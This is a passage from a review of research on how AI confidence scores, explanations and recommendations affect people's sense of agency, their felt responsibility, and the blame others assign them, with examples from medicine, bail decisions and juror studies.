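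Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, acknowledge that a feeling of control over an automated system can be an illusion. They think the feeling may still be worth encouraging, because operators who feel in control stay engaged and are more likely to notice errors, but they also say that creating such illusions raises ethical questions. One of those questions is about responsibility, since a display that made a doctor feel in control of decisions she could not really influence would make her more willing to accept blame for them.

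### Two measures of agency that can disagree

Researchers can ask people how much control they had, or they can use an indirect measure called *temporal binding*. When someone deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the gap usually seems shorter than it was. Researchers ask the person to estimate the gap, then subtract its true length. For example, someone who estimates a 750-millisecond gap at 600 milliseconds has shortened it by 150 milliseconds. Researchers treat more shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. People can't easily adjust these estimates to make a good impression, as they might if asked whether they had been in charge.

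It is less clear what temporal binding measures. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reviews experiments in which people perceived a shorter gap between two events that nobody had intended, as long as one caused the other. Some researchers have also found that the perceived gap shortens about as much after involuntary movements as after voluntary ones, although others have not. Temporal binding may therefore show how strongly people connect a cause with its effect, whether or not they feel they made a decision.

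Le and colleagues ran two online experiments in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red before they did. In some blocks they worked alone. In others they had a virtual partner, a simple program set to stop the circle on 30% of trials. After each trial, participants reproduced the gap between a tone and a change in the circle's colour, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

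| | Working alone | With a partner who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Control rating, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Estimated gap ÷ true gap, first experiment | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Estimated gap ÷ true gap, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People reported less control when they worked with the artificial partner, but they also judged the gap between action and outcome to be shorter. This shortening, called temporal binding, is normally taken as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The evidence for the lower ratings is very strong. The evidence for the difference in temporal binding is modest, with the combined results about three times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. Still, a researcher who used only temporal binding would have concluded that working with an artificial partner strengthens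 people's sense of agency, the opposite of what the ratings suggest.

In the second experiment, when Bobby only watched, people rated their control about as highly as when they worked alone (69.7). The partner's ability to act, rather than mere presence, reduced their feeling of control. A system that can act without the user may therefore weaken this feeling whether or not it shows its confidence.

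The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports a study of people who gave a computer an instruction that it then carried out. Temporal binding suggested that participants had a sense of agency over the computer's immediate action but not over the final outcome. Yet participants judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility can't rely on an intuitive feeling of agency and should encourage them to reflect on what they have done.

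Even a direct rating of control does not measure how responsible someone feels. A doctor may have complete control over whether she clicks "accept" and still think the developer is responsible for the result, while a doctor who had almost no control on an understaffed ward may feel responsible for a patient's death for years. Felt responsibility also depends on what people knew, what else they could have done and what they thought their job was. *Owning what one did not make* (2026), a theoretical paper on creative work with AI, proposes the untested hypothesis that people who experience more agency over a work will feel more answerable for it, if their knowledge, duties and authority are the same.

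### Unreliable systems and visible confidence

If users feel more responsible when a system shows doubt, the effect should be largest when the system is often wrong. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023), Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian repeated the dot task with three assistance systems: on average, one was less accurate than the participants, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each system's displayed confidence reflected both its own accuracy and the difficulty of the trial. They analysed data from 34 people, who each completed 432 trials, and measured the sense of agency only through temporal binding.

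When people saw the system's confidence, they shortened the gap by an average of 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 milliseconds with the most reliable one. When the confidence was hidden, reliability made no detectable difference, even though people could still recognise a poor system because they learned after every trial whether the answer had been right. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that visible confidence helped people judge how much effort a task required, and that they took more control when the system was weak.

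This is probably the best evidence that showing a system's uncertainty makes people more involved, but it does not clearly apply to individual predictions. The systems' confidence scores were lower on hard trials than on easy ones. If a low score on a given trial strengthened the sense of agency, people who could see the scores should have shown more binding on hard trials. The paper reports no such effect. With only 34 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small one, but the difference they found was between whole systems, which participants encountered in separate sets of trials.

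Visible confidence also did not reliably strengthen the sense of agency overall. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but the paper does not list it among the statistically significant results. Going by the published averages, people shortened the gap by about 150 milliseconds when the confidence was visible and 138 when it was hidden. When it was hidden, they shortened the gap more if the system made the choice (156 milliseconds) than if they made it themselves (121), which is again the opposite of what a measure of felt responsibility should show.

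### How much of the decision is the user's own

Responsibility can also mean a person's actual contribution to a decision, which researchers can calculate from behaviour. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define a user's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about their choice that remains once the system's output is known:

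Responsibility = H(*X* | *Y*) ÷ H(*X*)

Here *X* is the user's choice and *Y* is the system's output. H is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

H(*X*) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*)

A choice between two equally common options has an entropy of 1 bit. H(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains once the system's recommendation is known. If the user always follows the recommendation, no entropy remains and the responsibility is 0. It is 1 if the user's choices are statistically independent of the recommendations.

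An invented example, which is not Douer and Meyer's, shows what a confidence display might do to this measure. Suppose a model predicts cancer for half of a doctor's patients. Without seeing any scores, she follows 80% of its predictions of each kind, so she also diagnoses cancer in half of the patients and H(*X*) is 1. Her responsibility is

−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.72

Now the hospital adds a confidence score, which is high for half the patients and low for the rest. The doctor follows 95% of the high-confidence predictions and 65% of the low-confidence ones. Her choices are still evenly balanced within each half.

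| | Predictions followed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| No score shown, all patients | 80% | 0.72 |
| Score shown, high-confidence predictions | 95% | 0.29 |
| Score shown, low-confidence predictions | 65% | 0.93 |
| Score shown, all patients | 80% | 0.61 |

The doctor follows the model as often as before, but her responsibility rises for the patients about whom the model is unsure and falls overall. The average falls because she was already fairly unpredictable. Following 65% of the low-confidence predictions instead of 80% adds only 0.21, whereas following 95% of the high-confidence ones instead of 80% removes 0.44. Even if she followed only half of the low-confidence predictions, which would give the maximum of 1 for those patients, her average would still be lower than before, at 0.64. The more a score influences which predictions she follows, the more of her behaviour someone could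 predict from the model's output.

The formula measures how independent a doctor's decisions are of the system, and deciding independently can be a mistake. Someone who tossed a coin for every patient would have a responsibility of 1. A doctor whose responsibility falls when the confidence score is shown may be making better decisions, so the fall is no reason to hide the score.

The measure also doesn't always distinguish influence from agreement. Suppose half of the patients have cancer, and a doctor and a model each diagnose 90% of patients correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree on 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which gives the doctor a responsibility of 0.68, even if she never looks at the model's predictions. A good doctor using a good model will therefore always appear to share some of her responsibility with the model.

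Douer and Meyer set out the general form of the measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It averages over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine how responsible a doctor was in one patient's case. It also assumes that the statistical behaviour of the person and the system together stays the same over time, so it fits poorly while a doctor is still working out how far to trust a new model.

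### Whether people notice how much they contribute

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts and whether they are aware of their own contribution. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A system showed a red light for items it classified as defective and a green light for the others. The researchers made the task easier for half of the students by reducing the overlap. Each student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

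The table compares the responsibility a perfectly rational inspector would have with the responsibility the researchers measured in the students' choices. The last column gives the students' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

| Inspector and system | Rational | Measured | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, better system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
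| Easy task, better system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

People contributed less when the system was better, and they noticed that they did. The largest departure from the model came from students with the hard task and the better system, whose higher responsibility came from relying on the system far too little. They told defective items from good ones less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to follow the lights every time.

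The students' ratings were averages of their answers to three questions: whether they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on these more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the system. Douer and Meyer call this subjective responsibility, but it is closer to a judgement of how much the students contributed, and they did not ask the students whether a missed defect would have been their fault.

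In a separate question, participants rated how much they agreed that a human aided by the system remains responsible for the classification. Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weaker system, and 5.0 or 4.3 with the better one, depending on the task. Students with the hard task rated their own contribution with the better system at only 2.5, but still leaned towards agreeing that the human was responsible. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem able to think that someone contributed little and is still responsible.

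The students' ratings depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they actually contributed. If the same holds for confidence displays, high scores could make people feel that they contribute less because the system seems more capable, even if they follow it no more often than before. Douer and Meyer did not test this.

### When a warning is right only half the time

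The second experiment comes closer to a confidence display. Thirty new students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but had different thresholds for giving a red light. One used the threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other gave a red light even on weak evidence of a defect, so it caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. Its red lights were right only 51% of the time and its green lights 99%.

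The students' measured responsibility was 85% with the oversensitive system and 43% with the other. The model had predicted 73% and 12%. Their own ratings were also higher with the oversensitive system, at 4.2 compared with 2.3. A red light that is right half the time is in effect a low-confidence prediction, and the students responded to it by making more of the decision themselves and recognised that they had. This fits the idea that users take more responsibility when a system is less certain, at least if responsibility means contribution to the decision.

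However, the students also paid too little attention to the green lights. A rational inspector would have accepted an item with a green light unless it was extremely long, but the students used almost the same cut-off for length whichever light they saw. They had to learn from experience how reliable each colour was, and they seem to have noticed the system's many false alarms but not how reliable its green lights were. If they had seen "99%" beside each green light, they might have accepted more of those items, which would have made them more accurate and, by Douer and Meyer's measure, less responsible.

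Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, average measured responsibility correlated strongly with both the model's predictions (*r* = 0.98) and the students' average ratings (*r* = 0.94). These are correlations between group averages, so they don't show that individual students judged their own contribution this accurately.

### Having a real choice

A confidence score leaves all the user's options open, whereas some decision aids remove options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing options affects how morally responsible people feel. In the preregistered experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six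 actions available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with one available action felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. People with two actions did not detectably differ from people with six, so these judgments seem to have depended on whether people had any choice at all.

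People with one action had made the fastest and most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies. They could still refuse the remaining action, but hardly anyone did, probably because refusing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices. They warn that designers might add them to make supervisors feel responsible without giving them any means of preventing harm.

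In the 2022 dot experiment, taking away people's choice strengthened their sense of agency, whereas in the drone experiment it weakened their felt responsibility. The tasks were very different, since the dot task had right answers and no serious consequences, while everyone in the drone experiment had just watched a crash. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that whatever strengthens a sense of agency also makes people feel responsible.

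The drone result suggests that a confidence score might affect felt responsibility in two ways. A low score could make the alternatives look like real options, and the user might then feel more responsible for choosing among them. A very high score might make the user feel less responsible if it makes overruling the model seem unreasonable, especially to someone who expects to have to justify it. The user would still have a choice, but might feel almost as if there were only one button. Faas and colleagues showed no confidence scores, so both possibilities remain untested.

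The drone study also leaves it unclear whether people who felt less responsible held anyone else more responsible. According to its abstract, people's judgements about the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, but according to its results section, they differed significantly between having one action and having six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ. People do not necessarily treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so someone can feel less responsible without assigning more responsibility to others.

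### Explanations that shift responsibility to the AI

Explanations are another way to make a system more transparent, and their effects have been mixed. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants also saw which features of an item had most influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

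People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong advice, once the researchers controlled for other attitudes. But they also considered the AI more competent and attributed more of the responsibility to it, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects for correct advice.

This study comes closest to providing evidence that a feature meant to inform users can also let them shift responsibility to the system. If confidence scores had the same effect, people might check less carefully because the system seemed to be in charge. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility themselves, so the links between these ratings and the mistakes are correlations. People who were already inclined to accept advice might also have been inclined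 to hold the AI responsible for it. A low confidence score also draws attention to possible errors in a way that an explanation usually does not.

In *Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026), people in a simulated self-driving car felt less in control when an AI helped make the decisions, and explanations partly restored their sense of control. The most effective explanations gave both the reason for the immediate manoeuvre and the broader goal. Explanations helped less when people had stated what they wanted to do and the outcome was different. Together, the two studies suggest that transparency could make people feel more in control and also more willing to hold the AI responsible, though no one has shown both effects in the same people.

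### What a direct test would need

Many experiments on confidence scores could have measured felt responsibility by adding a question such as "How responsible do you feel for this decision?" after each answer, though the design would still have needed some care.

To test whether seeing the model's confidence affects felt responsibility, researchers would have to compare the same cases with the scores shown and hidden. Comparing cases with high and low scores would not be enough, because the low scores would mostly belong to harder cases, and difficulty may have its own effect. In a 2022 experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues unexpectedly found a stronger sense of agency on harder trials.

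Researchers would need to report responsibility ratings separately for high and low confidence scores, because the average can hide opposite effects. Suppose people rate their responsibility at 5 out of 7 without scores, 5.5 when they see a low score and 4.5 when they see a high one. If high and low scores are equally common, the average with scores is still 5, and the display appears to have no effect. If four-fifths of the scores are high, the average drops to 4.7, and the display appears to reduce responsibility. Two hospitals could therefore get different results from the same display because their patients produce different proportions of high and low scores.

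It also matters when people are asked how responsible they feel. A doctor may feel fully responsible when she accepts a model's 95% confident prediction that a patient has no tumour, and feel less responsible because of the 95% only after the patient comes back with one. Researchers could ask people both before and after they learn the outcome, and include enough wrong predictions at every confidence level to test whether high confidence becomes an excuse only after a mistake. People in the drone experiment were asked about responsibility only after a crash, and the 2023 dot experiment measured temporal binding before people knew whether they had been right, so neither can show how felt responsibility changes once people learn the outcome.

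## How others assign blame, and how being accountable changes decisions

However responsible a doctor feels for a missed tumour, the patient's family, the hospital and perhaps a jury will judge her responsibility for themselves. They will know how the case ended, and they may have a record of how confident the model was when she made her decision. A confidence score that helped her judge the case can later count for or against her, and expecting this may change her decision.

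### How clinicians divide the blame

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI agents that prescribe drugs without a clinician approving each prescription. Utah is already piloting such a system for prescription renewals. In four hypothetical cases, an agent prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the hospital, the overseeing clinician and the patient were.

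In two of the cases, the agent issued the prescription without showing its confidence or sending the case for review. In the other two, it showed its confidence and sent the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. In each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one case and high in the other.

When the clinician had reviewed the case, respondents assigned the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the agent's confidence had been high (p < 0.05). When nobody had reviewed it, they assigned the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if confidence had been high (p = 0.004). LaRocco and colleagues think clinicians accept more responsibility for a judgement when the uncertainty is acknowledged, and see a confident, unreviewed error as a severe design failure.

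The drop in the clinician's responsibility is small, equivalent to about one respondent in six lowering the clinician's rating by one point and the rest changing nothing. It could also be due to chance. The comparisons between high and low confidence were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Five parties and two pairs of cases allow ten comparisons, so a simple correction would require p to be below 0.005 (0.05 ÷ 10). The increase for the AI company would meet that threshold, but the decrease for the clinician might not.

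The survey also can't isolate the effect of displaying the model's confidence. Whenever the clinician saw the confidence, they had also reviewed and approved the prescription, and people would probably blame someone more for approving a harmful prescription than for never seeing it. A better test would include a clinician who reviewed the same case without seeing the confidence. The case where a clinician reviews a prescription despite the model's high confidence is also odd, because the escalation mechanism in the survey sends cases to a clinician only when confidence is low.

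In all four cases, respondents held the organisations more responsible on average than the individuals. The evidence for this gap was weakest when the clinician had approved a low-confidence prescription (p = 0.017, versus p < 0.001 for the others). But the average for individuals includes the patient, whom respondents blamed least every time, so it understates how much they blamed the clinician. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and they were judging someone in their own position. Several wrote that they feared liability for the AI's mistakes, and one commented, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

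LaRocco and colleagues argue that blame should depend on the source of the uncertainty. They would hold the clinician who makes the final choice responsible for aleatoric uncertainty, and place more of the blame for epistemic uncertainty on the developer. The survey did not test this, because the four cases did not explain why confidence was low. Respondents wanted different displays for the two kinds of uncertainty. When the evidence favoured no single drug (aleatoric), 71% wanted to see the competing options with confidence values. When the patient's profile was rare in the training data (epistemic), only 37% wanted this, and 47% preferred to see the patient's clinical data with no recommendation.

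### Jurors and a missed abnormality

Jurors are likely to be further from the doctor's position. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 US adults judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

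| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that the AI's agreement did not reliably protect the radiologist in either lawsuit, compared with having no AI (p = 0.33 and 0.77), but disagreeing with a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. A radiologist who expects to be judged this way gains little legal protection from the AI and takes on a new risk each time she overrules it.

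Participants knew from the start that the patient had been bleeding. They did not judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and ordered a needless treatment, so the experiment measured the penalty for only one kind of mistake. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, covered more possibilities by asking 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice, which was either standard or unusual, and whose decision then harmed the patient. Legal scholars had argued that following unusual advice would increase a doctor's liability. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow such advice are probably safer than many think.

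Jury research may not apply everywhere. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. In some other legal systems, court-appointed experts determine liability, and they may know better than jurors how often medical AI is wrong.

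Following an AI's advice does not necessarily transfer much blame to it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed or defied advice to act selfishly or generously. When decision-makers followed the advice, participants shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They did not punish decision-makers less for following a human than for following an AI.

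### Error rates and confidence scores

The error rate in the third row of the table was a *false omission rate*, the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that once they learn it makes mistakes, they become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. That explanation doesn't fully account for the drop from 50% to 33%, because that radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may have concluded that a bleed missed by both the radiologist and a usually reliable system must have been hard to see.

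An error rate describes the whole system, whereas a confidence score applies to one patient. Suppose an AI clears 1,000 brain scans and 20 of them contain a bleed, giving it a false omission rate of 2%. The AI might have given 900 of those scans a 99% chance of being clear and the other 100 an 89% chance. If 9 scans in the first group and 11 in the second contained a bleed, its scores would be perfectly calibrated.

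A radiologist who missed a bleed in either group could tell the jury that the AI's negative results are wrong only 2% of the time. If the jury also saw the AI's confidence score for that scan, a score of 99% would probably strengthen her defence, but one of 89% could weaken it by showing that she had a reason to look again. Similarly, if the AI flagged a bleed and she overruled it, a high rate of false alarms would make her decision look ordinary, but a 95% score on that scan could make it look reckless. Bernstein and colleagues tested only overall error rates, so their results don't show that disclosing confidence scores would protect radiologists.

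### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The steps a radiologist takes before disagreeing with the AI also affect how people judge her. In a follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others that she had read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

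When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she did two readings (p = 0.0002). She made the same mistake in both versions, and made it twice in the two-reading version, yet people blamed her less when she had formed her own opinion first. The 52.9% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist with no AI, although the two experiments had different participants.

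The researchers simultaneously changed the number of readings and whether the radiologist saw the scan before the AI's answer. They acknowledge that an initial reading without the AI might be enough by itself. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice also takes more time, and hospitals may have bought the AI to save time.

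All these jurors judged invented cases from short descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that real cases are hard to study because most settle privately and the rest take years. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which circumstances increase blame than of how often radiologists would lose real cases.

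### Judging forecasters by the words they choose

A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is "unlikely", or that the chance is 10%, is making a forecast herself, even if the estimate came from a model. Gourdon and Beck (2011), in *When do we shoot the messenger?*, studied how people judge human forecasters who express uncertainty in different ways. Some forecasters used percentages. Others used positive phrases such as "it is possible", which draw attention to the event happening, or negative phrases such as "it is not certain", which draw attention to it not happening.

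In the first experiment, when forecasters predicted a good event, participants held them more responsible if they had used a negative phrase than if they had used a positive phrase or a percentage. Participants also held forecasters more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. Whether the forecaster had stated a high or low chance made no difference.

Later experiments had inconsistent results. In one, forecasters who gave round percentages, such as 70%, were blamed more after a bad outcome, but those who gave precise percentages, such as 71%, were not. Gourdon and Beck then repeated the experiment and also asked participants whether they would recommend the forecaster. This time precision had no effect, and participants held forecasters more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. They also held forecasters more responsible when the stated likelihood was high, but in the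 next experiment a low likelihood had this effect.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "responsible", which can mean credit for a good outcome as well as blame for a bad one. The results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. They suggest wording can affect blame, but they are too inconsistent for a designer to judge whether "71%" is safer than "70%" or "probably".

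### Whether accountability improves the use of advice

Organisations often try to prevent over-reliance by telling users that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this approach with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

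All participants received basic instructions. Some also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check the ratings. Others read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) |
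|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People who read about their responsibility agreed more strongly than the basic group that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.5 versus 2.6 out of 5). But the dashboard's records showed no reliable increase in their checking. People who read the warning did check more, opening nearly twice as many detailed pages as the basic group for the first job.

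Neither message reliably improved participants' choices. On average, participants already chose more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions higher than the basic group did (4.3 versus 3.7).

The experiment leaves open the possibility that responsibility usefully increases checking, since the 95% interval for the difference in detailed pages ran from about 4 fewer to 8 more than the basic group. Kupfer and colleagues had expected an increase because Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people checked automated advice more and made better decisions when they were responsible for their overall performance. A reminder of a legal duty may work less well because it gives people a reason to check without suggesting that anything is wrong. The warning did suggest a problem, but only with the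 system in general. A confidence score could also show which ratings to check first.

Money and deadlines can also raise the stakes. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Each correct answer earned $0.50. For a third of the reviews, participants also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and for another third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the $0.50. Depending on the group, they saw the AI's answer alone, with influential words highlighted or with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

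When participants could lose money, they spent about 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. The extra effort had small, mixed effects. With ChatGPT's explanations, for example, people became slightly worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The 30-second time limit did more harm. Participants rushed, taking only about 20 seconds, and their accuracy fell. One reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

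The task may explain why the threat of losing money helped so little. People are right about such reviews only 55% of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on. The researchers also chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and participants saw no confidence scores that might have helped them decide when to doubt it. Pressure can make people think harder, but it doesn't give them the information they need to tell good advice from bad. Pressure might help more if people had an informative score or real expertise.

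The kind of incentive may matter too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance results partly from misaligned incentives in the design of AI-assisted tasks, and not only from users' failings. For example, if a company rewards staff only for the number of cases they finish, they still have a reason to click "accept" even when reminded that they are responsible.

A registered trial by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is designed to test accountability for an AI's errors more directly. Participants forecast demand for products with an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. The researchers will measure the *weight on advice*:

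Weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has given the forecast a weight of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The researchers will also compare forecasts with actual demand. A second experiment will separate three parts of accountability: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment will have about 400 participants. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of December 2027.

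### Following a confident model for protection

Accountability can also make people follow advice they don't believe. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists who protect themselves by accepting AI flags they doubt send patients for unnecessary scans and tests, which raise healthcare costs for everyone.

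*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) describes this behaviour mathematically, assuming that an error is worse for decision-makers if they made it against a recommendation. This makes them follow recommendations more often. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a model about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question and thinks the model is right about 40 of them. She expects to make 40 mistakes if she always overrules it and 60 if she always follows it. But if the penalty for a mistake is 2 when she overrules the model and 1 when she follows it, her total penalty is 40 × 2 = 80 for overruling and 60 × 1 = 60 for following. She is better off following the model, although she expects 20 more patients to get the wrong diagnosis.

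More generally, if a mistake made with the model's advice costs her 1 and a mistake made against it costs 1 + *d*, she will follow the model whenever she thinks its chance of being right is above

1 ÷ (2 + *d*)

With no extra penalty for wrongly overruling the model, the threshold is 50%. A confidence score might change this penalty, *d*, as well as her beliefs. If *d* were 0.5 for a prediction with 60% confidence and 3 for one with 95%, the thresholds would be 40% and 20%. She might then accept the second prediction even if she thought it had only a 25% chance of being right, because wrongly overruling it would look so bad.

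A low score could do the opposite by giving her a documented reason to overrule the model. Showing confidence might therefore make defensive decisions less common when the model's confidence is low and more common when it is high. If the model is overconfident, the scores would reduce the blame on doctors who accept its errors and increase the blame on those who catch its errors but are occasionally wrong.

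Evidence from real decisions comes mostly from American courts, and it concerns recommendations and risk scores rather than a model's confidence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges facing less blame for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended the same decision. Judges might also have found the recommendations persuasive. In the abstract published by the Minneapolis Fed, Albright describes the mechanism more cautiously, as a change in the cost of certain decisions.

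Officials can also use a score to defend a decision they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes how judges selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Similarly, a doctor who follows a model's advice could record its confidence when it is 95% but leave it out when it is 60%. If the system stores every score automatically, she can't omit the low ones from the record.

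More scrutiny may not lead people to use a model's predictions better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail decisions around judicial elections, when judges face more public attention. The judges temporarily changed their release decisions, but rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that such scrutiny would not lead judges to use predictive algorithms more effectively. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that concern about appearances can push people toward a model's advice or away from it. One doctor might follow a model to look careful, and another might overrule it to look competent.

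Someone who follows a 95% prediction out of fear of blame behaves just like someone who finds it convincing, so measuring reliance can't tell them apart. Researchers could ask participants how likely they think the model is to be right, after they see the score but before they decide. They could then tell a randomly chosen group that a review board will see both the score and their decision. If people in this group are more likely than the others to follow predictions they think are probably wrong, they are using the score to protect themselves from blame.

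## How users learn from results what the confidence is worth

A doctor who uses the same model for a year will see many of its predictions confirmed or refuted. If diagnoses with a score of 90% are right only 70% of the time, she could notice this and start to read "90%" as 70%, so the miscalibrated score would mislead her only for a while. In the city-photograph experiment described earlier, a short practice session with feedback was not enough for people to learn this kind of adjustment. In a more recent experiment, people saw more outcomes and a much clearer signal, and most learned quickly.

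### Fifty rounds with a distorted score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds to learn what an AI's confidence meant. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately whether they were right, and earned one cent if they were. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness.

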